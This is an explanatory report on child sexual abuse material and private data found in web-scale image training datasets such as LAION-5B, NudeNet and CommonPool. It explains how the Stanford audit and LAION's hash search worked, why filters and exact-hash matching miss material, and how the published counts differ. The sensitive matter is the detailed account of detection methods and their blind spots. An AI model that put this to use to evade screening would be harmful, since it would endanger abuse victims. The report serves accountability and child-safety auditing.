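# Illegal content in web-scale AI training data: how it is found and whether its influence on outputs can be traced

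## What is a web-scale training dataset, and how does illegal material get into it?

A web-scale training dataset is a collection of hundreds of millions or billions of items that software has gathered from the public internet for a machine-learning model to learn from. Datasets for image generators consist of pictures, each paired with a short text. The best-known public one is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) released in March 2022. It lists 5.85 billion pairs, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a widely copied text-to-image generator. In a Stanford Internet Observatory study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse among the pictures the dataset pointed to. LAION took its datasets offline.

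Nobody had picked those images or any others in the dataset. Buschek and Thorp calculated in *Models All The Way Down* that a person working full-time would need 781 years to look at every image for one second each.

### From web page to link table

LAION began with the archives of Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. LAION used the part of the archives that contains information about the pages, including their links and image tags, but no pictures. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how software searched this part for image tags with alt text, the description that a web author attaches to a picture for screen readers and search engines. For each match, the software extracted the picture's web address and alt text. About 300 rented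 machines then downloaded the pictures, and the software dropped any image-text pair with a file under 5 kilobytes or a text under five characters.

What remained went to CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits a picture. CLIP converts a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in the version LAION used), and converts a text into another list of the same length. A photograph of a dog in snow and the words "dog in snow" end up close together. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists *u* and *v*:

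cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. LAION discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), which announced the dataset, reports that the team chose these cut-offs by inspecting test results. The filter removed about nine in ten of the more than 50 billion candidate pairs.

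Raising that cut-off by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs, or about 16% of the dataset. Real scores stay far below 1. Buschek and Thorp found only 22,645 pairs above 0.5, and the highest scorers were mostly pictures with their own caption printed in them. The score measures only how well the text fits the picture, so an accurately described picture passes regardless of what it shows or who objects to its being online.

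LAION tried to filter illegal material out of the predecessor dataset, LAION-400M, because it could not guarantee that Common Crawl was free of it. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes the process. CLIP compared each picture with a list of category words and tagged it as sexual, doubtful or neither. The software then dropped pairs tagged sexual or doubtful if their text or embedding suggested a minor. In a hand check of 3,456 samples, the tagger had caught 4 of 12 sexual pictures and wrongly flagged 73 others. Twelve pictures are too few for a reliable rate, but the filter could not catch illegal pictures that the tagger missed, because it looked for minors only among tagged pictures.

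For LAION-5B, the team again used CLIP embeddings to remove illegal content. It tagged other sexual pictures, about 3% of the total, and let users decide whether to exclude them. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel criticised LAION for relying on its own keywords, some of which were legal concepts that a picture model has never learned. A child-safety organisation could have checked the pictures against its records of known abuse imagery during the crawl.

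The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* names mainstream social media and popular adult video sites among the sources of the images. Many large platforms scan for known abuse imagery, usually at upload. Thiel guessed that much of the material was posted before the platforms began scanning, or before child-safety bodies had catalogued it, though he told Hendrix that this gave the platforms the benefit of the doubt. A broad crawl collects old posts along with new ones.

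### One table, many copies

LAION published a table in which each row gives a picture's address, its text, its width and height, the similarity score, and the estimated probabilities that the picture carries a watermark and that it is sexual or otherwise unsafe. After the Stanford study, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web, with no images". To train a model, a developer runs a program that visits each address and saves what it finds there. Ten machines take about a week to do this for all of LAION-5B.

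Later datasets work the same way. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps for DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion pairs that another research group released in April 2023. CommonPool draws on the same web archive, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, and is distributed as a table with a download script. Users have downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times.

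Copies of LAION-5B therefore differ, because each contains what the links returned in the week it was downloaded, and links stop working over time. Thiel told Hendrix that about 30% of the addresses he checked in late 2023 no longer worked, though he was checking pictures he had selected as likely to be abusive, which hosts have more reason to remove. For CommonPool, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* that they could still download 9.8 million items from a sample of 12.8 million. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports almost the same share for a far larger crawl, in which 76.1% of 372 million addresses returned a file. Neither of these download rates shows that the files are the original ones, because the owner of an address can change the picture there at any time.

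In the documentation of LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues advise people who want a picture removed to ask the hosting website to delete it, after which "it will be automatically removed from LAION-5B". Deleting the picture does break the dataset's link to it, but copies that people downloaded earlier remain, and so does whatever a model learned from the picture.

Lee and colleagues point out that the table also omits the page that displayed a picture. It records the file's location, which is often a delivery server that reveals little about the owner. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person who uploads a picture from the data subject, the person it shows, who may not know about the upload. Schuhmann and colleagues counted a website's crawler settings as its users' consent to crawling, but conceded that the people in the pictures, who were not notified, "might not have given their consent"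 to the upload.

### How an image generator learns from the pairs

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Training teaches it the removal. The training software takes a picture *x*₀ and blends it with random noise ε:

*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The quantity ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step, where the picture is nearly intact, to almost 0 at the last, where only noise is left. A neural network receives the blend *x*ₜ, the step number *t* and the caption *c*, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The error is the squared distance between that estimate and the noise that the software really added:

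‖ε − ε_θ(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖²

θ stands for the network's weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers that determine its output. After each batch of pictures, the software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

To generate a picture, a user supplies a caption and the software starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the software subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats a few dozen times until a picture is left. The caption steers the result because certain words often appeared with certain shapes during training. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture to save computing power. Its early versions encoded captions with the text half of a CLIP model, the same type of model that helped choose the training pairs.

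The weights of such a model fill a few gigabytes. According to Schuhmann, LAION-400M fills ten terabytes with every picture shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and LAION-5B is fourteen times larger. A model therefore cannot contain a copy of everything it trained on, but it can memorize some pictures, meaning that it stores them in such a way that it can output near copies. More often, a picture only slightly changes weights that millions of other pictures have also changed. The model can then combine concepts it learned from separate pictures, such as an astronaut and a horse, in a scene that no training picture showed, which is called composition.

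### The material, and who may look at it

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18. Possessing it is a crime almost everywhere. US federal law covers photographs, film and computer-generated pictures (quoted in Gupta, 2024, *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection uses a somewhat wider category, CSAEM, which also includes exploitation.

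For an audit, the most important distinction is between known and new material. Known material is imagery that an authorised body has already reviewed and fingerprinted, which means software has computed a short code, called a hash, from the file. A computer can compare hashes without showing anyone the images. New material hasn't been reviewed in this way, so its hash isn't on any list, even if the image is old.

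Non-consensual intimate imagery is a separate category, consisting of sexual or nude pictures taken or shared without the consent of the person shown. The law on it varies more from country to country. The Stanford study, as quoted by 404 Media, concludes that holding a downloaded copy of LAION-5B "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images", an estimate that excludes intimate imagery. In practice, the categories can be hard to tell apart. Thiel mentioned to Hendrix nude mirror selfies whose subjects may or may not be adults and in most cases never wanted the pictures distributed.

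Ordinary researchers cannot settle such doubts by looking at the material, because viewing or holding it is a crime for most people. Thiel gave this as a reason why the contents of LAION-5B had "stayed in limbo". Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April of that year, but nobody had measured the problem.

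A few organisations are allowed to view suspected CSAM. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports from online platforms and the public, and keeps hashes of confirmed images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain assesses reports, gets pages taken down and maintains its own hash list. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) runs Canada's national tip line and searches the web for known images. An outside auditor has to rely on these organisations' analysts or hash lists. In the Stanford study, software sent image URLs to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft matching service. C3P's analysts viewed and classified the matches, and NCMEC gave access to a set of its hashes. No one at Stanford viewed abuse imagery. LAION was working with the IWF on filtering when it withdrew its datasets.

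### Listed, trained on, reproducible, influential

People discussing these findings often conflate four claims that need different evidence: that a dataset listed a picture, that a developer trained a model on it, that the model can reproduce it, and that the picture changed a particular output.

An illegal file is listed in a dataset if a row of the dataset's table contains the file's address. If the file now at that address matches the hash of known illegal material, that comes close to proving the table listed it, but the file may have changed since the table was published.

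A picture listed in the dataset reaches a model only if the developer chose a part of the dataset that includes its row, the link worked on the day of the download, and no filter removed the picture. Stable Diffusion was trained on the English-language part of LAION-5B and two special selections, one of high-resolution pictures and one of attractive pictures. Confirming that a particular picture was used is hard even when the picture is harmless. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) needed examples that had certainly been in Stable Diffusion's training set, but found about 10% of the links dead and could not guarantee that every picture had been used. The Stanford Internet Observatory still announced that models had trained directly on CSAM. That is a safe inference for the material as a whole, because outside analysts verified more than a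 thousand images that were still online in late 2023, and the first Stable Diffusion models drew on a broad cross-section of the dataset. For any single picture, it is only a probability. A picture that vanished before the audit may well have been in the training set too, and no check of live links will find it.

A model cannot necessarily reproduce a picture it was trained on. Hong and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion can generate almost identical versions of some training pictures when given their original captions, but this has to be demonstrated for each picture. Gupta therefore overstates the case in writing that models trained on CSAM "inherently possess the ability to produce near exact replicas".

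A picture influenced an output if the model would have produced something different without it. This can happen even if the model never reproduces the picture. Conversely, a model might generate abuse imagery without having trained on any, by combining what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary photographs of children. Because of that risk, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether developers can protect a model by removing all pictures of children from its training data. Thiel had set out to measure how far CSAM may have played a role in training, but after the study he told Hendrix that somebody still needed to find out how the material had affected the model. The direct way would be to retrain the same model without those pictures and compare the two versions.

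## What was found in LAION-5B, and how?

The Stanford audit grew out of a complaint made in August 2022, when somebody reported an entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts datasets and models, because the entry's caption seemed to concern paedophilia. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), one of the dataset's engineers answered seven months later that the link was dead and the entry was gone. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had noticed the report, found a Spanish caption in the dataset that appeared to describe child exploitation, and alerted Thiel. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, meanwhile wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for abuse material and had found none.

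Captions could not settle the argument, but Thiel's group had access to PhotoDNA because it already ran all the social media material it collected through the service, even for studies of disinformation. Thiel submitted a sample of the suspicious URLs and, he told Hendrix, got no matches. He could infer very little from this about the other five billion entries, so in September 2023 he started looking for a way to search them.

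### Choosing where to look

PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second. At that rate, checking every address would have taken

5.85 × 10⁹ / 5 = 1.17 × 10⁹ seconds,

which is about 37 years. Stanford could have gone faster by downloading the pictures and fingerprinting them on its own machines, but it would then have possessed any illegal images among them.

Thiel therefore had to sample. He eventually found about one suspected entry per 1.8 million, so even half a million addresses drawn at random would most likely have contained none. He selected entries partly by the words in their captions and mainly by LAION's own estimate of the probability that a picture was unsafe. The list was still long, so he started with the highest scores. LAION later found that removing most of the sexual pictures meant removing 176 million entries, and checking those alone with PhotoDNA would have taken more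 than a year.

This choice affects how far the results generalise. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the abuse material he found had an unsafe score above 0.9, but he had looked hardest among pictures with high scores. Of the finds he later reported to LAION, 92 scored below 0.95, so the material was not confined to the highest scores. An abuse image that LAION's software misclassified as a harmless family photograph had little chance of entering the first sample.

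### Matching and review

For each selected entry, Stanford's software sent the image's web address to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service. PhotoDNA fetched the image, computed a fingerprint of how it looks, compared that with fingerprints of known abuse imagery, and returned only the result to Stanford. Stanford recorded the addresses of images that matched and passed them to the Canadian centre C3P, partly through Project Arachnid, its system for detecting known images online.

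C3P's analysts opened the files and sorted them. Some matches could turn out to be unrelated to abuse. Others showed a person whose age the analysts could not judge by eye. For the rest, the analysts recorded the type of abuse shown.

A case from another dataset shows why this review matters. In *From Pixels to Prose*, Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran images from CommonPool through PhotoDNA while preparing a set of detailed captions. PhotoDNA matched 92 of roughly 6.2 million sampled images, about 27 times the rate of Stanford's suspected entries in LAION-5B. The team removed all 92 but thought they were likely false matches, because Google's Gemini model, which has its own child-safety filter, had flagged none of them. This is weak evidence, since a general filter can miss images that fingerprint matching catches. Without an authorised analyst's review of the files, it is unclear whether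 any of the matches were real.

Thiel had a second reason for wanting clean results, which was that he planned to use the confirmed cases as starting points for another search. If an unrelated image had been among them, that search would have returned more images like it.

### Searching for neighbours

That second search was a k-nearest-neighbour search on the CLIP embeddings that came with the dataset. Given a confirmed case with embedding *s*, the software returns the *k* entries whose embeddings *v*ᵢ have the highest cosine similarity cos(*s*, *v*ᵢ). The search compares only embeddings, so nobody has to see the starting picture or its neighbours.

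Thiel compared the nearest-neighbour search to a reverse image search, except that the results resemble the starting picture more in theme than in appearance. A neighbour may be another picture of the same victim, and 404 Media reported that related images of victims were close together. But a neighbour may also be lawful adult pornography, so Thiel sent the neighbours back to PhotoDNA to be checked.

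MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reproduces the figures for the first segment of the dataset's non-English entries. PhotoDNA had matched 27 entries there. The neighbour search found 2,773 further candidates, about a hundred for each starting picture. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those.

One in 22 of the live neighbours was therefore a match, which raised the segment's total from 27 to 115. The first selection had missed these new matches. The method is very efficient for an auditor who can make only a limited number of queries, but it searches only near what the auditor has already found. If the first pass contains no example of a certain kind of material, the search has no starting point for finding that kind.

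The 88 matches were copies of 43 different pictures, some of which appeared up to eight times. Duplicates are common throughout the dataset. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates, about 12% of all entries. Repeats matter for training because a model is more likely to produce something resembling a picture that appears many times in its training data. Thiel was also concerned that repetition reinforces the images of particular victims.

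### Two further checks

PhotoDNA recognises only known material. To look for new material, Thiel used a classifier from Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, that estimates the probability that a picture is CSAM. He ran it in a temporary cloud environment on pictures that PhotoDNA had not flagged, and sent the addresses of the highest-scoring ones to C3P. This step had the best chance of any in the audit of finding new material. The abstract of Thiel's report mentions "many new candidates" that outside parties later verified.

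The last check used cryptographic hashes, which change completely if a single bit of the file changes. The dataset's metadata included such hashes, and NCMEC gave Stanford access to its hashes of known abuse images. Comparing the two sets did not require visiting any addresses, so the query limit and dead links were not a problem. Thiel called this method "not the most desirable way to do it", because it misses copies that a website has resized or saved again. But the dataset had billions of entries, so even exact comparison produced a number of matches.

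### How many entries Stanford counted

Thiel found 3,226 "dataset entries of suspected CSAM", according to the report as quoted in The Blaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*, and said that third parties had confirmed much of it. 404 Media reported 1,008 externally validated instances. LAION describes these more precisely as links that still worked in December 2023 and led to "CSAM" or "likely CSAM".

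At least one detection method flagged 3,226 entries, and analysts confirmed 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 are unproven, but they cannot be assumed to be false alarms. The Stanford Internet Observatory wrote that C3P confirmed matches "where possible", and an analyst cannot confirm an image that has disappeared. The two figures are best reported separately.

Other figures went round in the press, mostly because reporters counted different things:

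| Figure | Where it appeared | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| "Hundreds" | Stanford Internet Observatory | Known images, without the new candidates |
| At least 1,008 | MediaPost | The validated instances |
| At least 1,679 | The Verge | "Illegal images", with no breakdown |
| At least 2,000 | 404 Media | Suspected entries, confirmed with third parties |
| More than 3,200 | Associated Press | All suspected entries, called "images" |

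The Associated Press figure in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) is the report's 3,226 rounded, though the story calls the entries images. 404 Media's figure of 2,000 is harder to reconcile with the report, because the same article opens with 1,008 validated instances. The 2,000 may include entries that matched NCMEC's hashes, since NCMEC had reviewed those pictures long before the audit, but 404 Media does not break the figure down. The Verge's figure, in *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), matches neither of the report's two totals.

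Some of the confusion may come from changes to Thiel's report. Stanford's library record gives 20 December 2023 as the publication date and lists seven modifications, six within the following week and the last on 23 April 2024. A journalist with an advance copy could have printed a number that Thiel later changed, but this is a guess because the record doesn't include details of the changes.

### LAION's own search

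LAION repeated the search in 2024 with a different method, comparing exact hashes of all the dataset's pictures with lists of abuse imagery without opening any links. It had computed the hashes in early 2023 so that users could check that a downloaded file was still the original. This followed research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on how an attacker could poison a dataset by swapping the pictures behind its links.

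Between February and April 2024 LAION obtained 14 million hashes from C3P and 2.2 million from the IWF, 16.2 million in all. Thiel supplied another 3,114 from his audit. LAION (2024) published the matches for each list and each part of the dataset:

| Source of the hashes | English entries | Other languages | No clear language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3P | 459 | 390 | 280 | 1,129 |
| IWF | 10 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
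| Stanford | 788 | 487 | 439 | 1,714 |

The lists total 2,861 links, but LAION removed 2,236 distinct links because many were on more than one list. LAION doesn't break down the overlap, but C3P and the IWF together account for at most 1,147 of the removed links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, were only on Stanford's list. That list had three times as many links as there were validated instances and included candidates that no analyst had confirmed, so 2,236 is not the number of confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B.

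Subtracting the other way gives 522 links that LAION found with the charities' hashes and could not have found with Stanford's. Some may lead to pictures that Thiel had come across in a slightly different file. Many probably lead to pictures he never checked, because they were not in his sample.

C3P's list was about six times as long as the IWF's but produced 63 times as many matches. One possible reason is that C3P works with a somewhat wider category of material, whereas the IWF's hashes covered images in three categories defined by UK law. C3P had also received Stanford's finds in 2023 and may have added them to its list before sharing it. A developer who had screened the dataset with the IWF's hashes alone would have found 18 links and might have concluded that the dataset was practically clean.

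At least 788 of the matched links were in the English part of the dataset, from which Stable Diffusion's developers drew.

### The dispute over scale

Hendrix asked Thiel how much larger the problem might be than what he had found. Thiel started from the roughly 30% of addresses that no longer worked. If the missing pictures were no different from the rest, the true number would be about 1.4 times (1/0.7) what he found. He suggested 30% to 50% more. He then gave a "gut feeling" of two to five times, since abuse images probably disappear faster than other pictures and much of the material was ambiguous. He did not say whether this multiplied the 1,008 validated instances, which would give 2,000 to 5,000, or the 3,226 suspected entries, which would give 6,500 to 16,000. He added that the total was "not massively bigger" than what he had detected.

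His report gives four reasons for calling the count a significant undercount. The industry's lists of known material are incomplete, pictures had gone offline, Stanford had no access to the original set of LAION images, and the software that scores pictures as unsafe makes mistakes. All four are sound, but none shows how large the undercount is, so the two-to-five range is an experienced investigator's hunch.

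LAION says the number was lower. It calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" for links to potential CSAM known to its partners in July 2024, and says this result refutes claims of "many thousands" of links. It expects that far fewer still worked, because child-safety organisations try to get such images removed.

This claim is reasonable if it covers only files that were identical to those on the lists and could still be reached through LAION-5B in the summer of 2024. LAION searched the entire dataset, which Thiel could not do, and it used two of the largest collections of hashes in existence, so 2,236 is a fair upper limit on the number of such files.

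However, a link that is dead now could still have supplied a training image, because developers may have downloaded the picture before it vanished. LAION's estimate of the number of dead links is also doubtful. LAION subtracts Stanford's 1,008 live links from its own 2,236 and concludes that the remaining 1,228 are very likely dead, because both searches used the same information from C3P. But Stanford had checked only a sample. A live link could be missing from the 1,008 because Thiel never sent it to PhotoDNA, or because nobody had confirmed what it showed.

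Exact matching does not support the broader claim that 2,236 is a ceiling for all suspected material in the original dataset. It counts only files that are identical, bit for bit, to files on a list, so it misses known pictures that a website has shrunk, converted or saved again, as well as all new material. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) says of dataset screening in general that the absence of a match is no evidence about whether a dataset contains unknown abuse material, let alone non-consensual intimate imagery. LAION's partners did not include NCMEC, so pictures known only to NCMEC would have shown up only if Thiel had already found them.

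LAION's own log suggests that exact matching misses many pictures. Thiel gave LAION 3,114 different hashes, and LAION found 1,714 matching links, so at least 1,400 of the hashes, or 45%, matched nothing. If the hashes came from pictures he had found through LAION-5B, as their number suggests, the search missed almost half of what an earlier audit had found in the same dataset. This may be because the files behind the links changed between early 2023, when LAION computed its hashes, and the audit that autumn. The supposed ceiling of 2,236 is also lower than Stanford's count of 3,226 suspected entries. It could be correct only if about a thousand of those entries were false alarms, which LAION could not show because it inspected none of the pictures.

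The overlap between the lists allows a separate, rough estimate of the total. The charities' hashes matched between 1,129 and 1,147 links, and Stanford's list contained 54% of these. If Stanford found the same share of everything that exact hashes can find, its 1,714 matches imply a total of about 3,200. C3P had reviewed Thiel's finds, so the charities' lists and Stanford's were not independent, which lowers the estimate. The unconfirmed candidates on Stanford's list raise it. Still, a total in the low thousands seems plausible for known material in unaltered files, and it is compatible with LAION's order of magnitude and the lower end of Thiel's range.

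No comparable estimate exists for altered copies or new material. Thiel suggested to Hendrix that a child-safety organisation could compute perceptual fingerprints of all the pictures it holds, to allow a more thorough comparison. Comparing these fingerprints with those of a full set of LAION-5B's pictures saved in 2022 would catch many of the altered copies. A classifier would still have to flag new material, and an analyst would have to review it.

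## What has been found in other datasets?

Researchers had warned about web-gathered pictures well before the Stanford audit. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu examined ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show, and listed 30 object categories that contained pictures of infants and children. These included "crib" and "bib", but also "umbrella", "computer keyboard" and "screwdriver", so searching for child-related labels would have missed many of the pictures. Birhane and Prabhu also criticised 80 Million Tiny Images, an MIT collection with slurs among its labels, and MIT withdrew it in the summer of 2020.

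Birhane and colleagues then examined LAION-400M. They found pornography, ethnic slurs and entries related to rape, according to the summary in *Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025). Later comparisons with the English part of LAION-5B found that enlarging the dataset had amplified hateful content, some of which remained after filtering for sexual material.

### A dataset for detecting nudity

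In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) reported a much higher concentration of known or suspected abuse material in the NudeNet dataset than Stanford had found in its search. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and adult pornography sites, and researchers and developers use it to build moderation tools and train software to recognise nudity. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a search that combined image matching with manual review and found nearly 680 pictures that C3P knows or suspects to be child sexual abuse and exploitation material (CSAEM) or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them show identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors.

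C3P also counted nearly 70 sexualised pictures of children who were, or looked, prepubescent, and more than 130 of older minors. Even if none of these groups overlap, they make up only about half of the 680. C3P doesn't break down the rest, which may include pictures that are harmful but legal, so 680 is not a count of confirmed illegal images.

That is still roughly one picture in a thousand, against one suspected entry per 1.8 million in LAION-5B. The difference is partly because NudeNet's compilers were collecting nudity. But even among LAION-5B's about 176 million sexual entries, Stanford's suspected finds come to only one in 55,000. The true gap is probably smaller, because Stanford sampled the dataset and C3P counted a wider category of material. C3P's figure is probably also too low, because its analysts did not search for abuse material that C3P didn't already know about.

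NudeNet had been available since June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data. C3P sent the site a removal notice, and the identified images are no longer available there. Unlike LAION-5B, NudeNet contained the images themselves, so anyone who downloaded the full set also received the abuse images.

C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used its pictures, or used a classifier trained on them. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the dataset, 29 had relied on the classifier, and at least eight had done neither. The researchers who used the dataset probably had illegal files on their computers without knowing it. Those who used only the classifier did not need the pictures, but their results depend on a model trained partly on abuse images. C3P does not explain how it chose the 50 works, so the proportions may be different among the rest.

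Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of technology, called the presence of known abuse material in such datasets "largely preventable". The pictures of known victims probably could have been kept out if they were already on a hash list in 2019 and someone with access to the list had checked the dataset.

C3P also wants university ethics boards to ask researchers where their data comes from. Boards may not see this as their job. When Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool for personal information, they read strangers' résumés and identity documents, but their university's board did not consider the audit human-subjects research because the data came from the web.

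### What companies report about their own data

C3P and Stanford could examine NudeNet and LAION-5B because both datasets were public. Most developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so outsiders learn about abuse material in it mainly through NCMEC. US companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC if they become aware of it. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, companies filed more than 12,000 reports in 2025 about CSAM that they said was in training data. That count excludes 1.1 million reports from Amazon, whose reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of its detections.

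NCMEC does not name the companies behind the 12,000 reports in its summary. The number of different pictures could be higher or lower than 12,000, because one report can contain several files and the same files are reported repeatedly. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that only 48% of the images that companies submitted that year, for all reasons, were unique. The companies themselves classified the material as CSAM from training data. NCMEC dropped that qualification when it repeated the figure in a blog post, but Amazon's false alarms are a good reason to keep it.

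The 12,000 may not include every report of material found in training data. NCMEC received another 133,000 reports that indicated a link to generative AI but gave no details about it. The reporting form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". Unless a company adds details, a report of an old picture in training data looks the same as a report of a newly generated one, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn points out in a letter quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*.

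The larger gap is that companies can only report material they look for. Using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary, and 78 companies had access to it at the end of 2025. Just over 300 companies filed reports of any kind that year. When a developer reports nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it searched its data and found nothing or never searched.

Outsiders also cannot check where the pictures came from, which hash lists a company used, or whether it removed the matches before or after training. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), Thiel called for more transparency about how companies gather and analyse their data and how they train their models. An Amazon spokesperson did not explain to the paper how the company had obtained the data.

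A lawsuit filed in California on 26 August 2026 may force xAI to disclose more about its training data. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that an anonymous plaintiff accuses xAI of using decades-old abuse images of the plaintiff to generate new ones through its Grok chatbot. Software can alter an existing photograph without having trained on abuse material, so this accusation alone is weak evidence about xAI's training data. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the complaint also alleges that xAI trains Grok on its own abusive outputs. Researchers cannot test these allegations without access to xAI's data.

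### Children in lawful photographs

Most pictures of people in web-scale datasets are lawful and not covered by any hash list, but they can still expose the people they show. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported in June that LAION-5B linked to 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states. In July, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported 190 photos of children from every Australian state and territory. Some captions or web addresses contained the child's name. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool.

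Families had posted some of the photos on personal blogs years before LAION-5B existed, and schools or hired photographers had uploaded others. Many did not seem to appear in online searches. One picture was a frame from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of YouTube's search results. Because a crawler needs only a link, it may easily collect pages that people would have trouble finding.

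Human Rights Watch looked at fewer than 5,850 entries in LAION-5B, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. If it had chosen these at random, the 170 photos of Brazilian children alone would imply about 170 million such photos in the full dataset, several times the number of children in Brazil. The researchers must have searched where they expected to find such photos. Their conclusion that many more remain is very likely correct, but nobody can calculate the number from their sample.

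The number of photos reported is unclear. LAION says it received 399 links, 41 in a first report and 358 in a second. It confirmed private information for only some of them, but removed every match as a precaution. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) counts children, 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian, and confirms that their photos are gone from the new version of the dataset. One photo can show several children, which may explain why the total of 720 children is twice the 360 photos in the two original reports. The number 358 refers to links in LAION's account and to Brazilian children in Human Rights Watch's, and neither organisation explains whether this is a coincidence.

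LAION and Human Rights Watch also disagreed about responsibility. LAION told Human Rights Watch that children and their guardians should have the photos removed from the web, calling this the most effective protection against misuse. The dataset's documentation contains much the same advice, and one of its creators gave it too when someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, according to Hong and colleagues. This advice is hard to follow for families that have never heard of the dataset.

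Human Rights Watch showed that the dataset listed the photos, which doesn't establish its claim that they "were used to train AI models". It also mentions Australian and Brazilian schoolgirls whose classmates or others made sexual deepfakes of them using photos from their social media profiles. Nothing in the reports connects those photos to LAION-5B.

Caetano and colleagues tried to detect pictures of children automatically so that all of them could be removed from a dataset, whatever they showed. They used #PraCegoVer, a collection of public Instagram posts with Portuguese captions, and cut it to 272,245 pictures by removing near-duplicates and posts whose text did not fit the picture. They then prompted LLaVA, a model that processes images and text, to classify whether each picture showed a real child with a visible face. It classified 41,900 pictures, or 15.4%, as doing so.

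It is unclear how many of these pictures really show children. In a hand-labelled test of 1,364 pictures, the chosen model found 99% of those with children but also flagged 24.4% of those without. The rate of false alarms in the full dataset must be lower, because at 24.4% the model would have flagged about 66,000 pictures even if none showed children. The test rate was probably higher because the team had deliberately included pictures that would confuse the model, such as scenes that resembled those in the children's pictures. Estimating the true rate would require checking a random sample of the 41,900 flagged pictures by hand.

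The model did worse on 100,000 pictures from Open Images, a set of photographs from Flickr. It missed 28% of the pictures labelled as showing a boy or girl. Some labels were wrong because annotators had marked many adult women as girls, but the model also mistook teenagers for adults. Small changes in the wording of the question could also greatly affect the results. Another version of LLaVA found 87% of the children in the first test when asked a simple question, but only about 15% when asked the more detailed question that the team eventually chose.

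A developer who relied on such a filter would therefore discard many harmless pictures and still keep some that show children. Developers of closed models may have the same problem on a larger scale. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) cites reports that Meta trained generative models on public posts, including photos of children on adults' accounts.

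### Passports, résumés and faces

Hong and colleagues searched CommonPool more broadly for personal information. In April 2025 they downloaded its smallest version, a random 0.1% of the entries. They used software to read any text inside the pictures and flag possible names, identity numbers and similar details. The software made many mistakes, such as treating random digits as account numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged pictures by eye before counting them.

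The material found included credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. Some of the passports and birth certificates belonged to children. One caption gave the full name and health condition of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed. Many of the children's pictures came from news articles or blogs, where parents may well have agreed to publication but are unlikely to have agreed to AI training.

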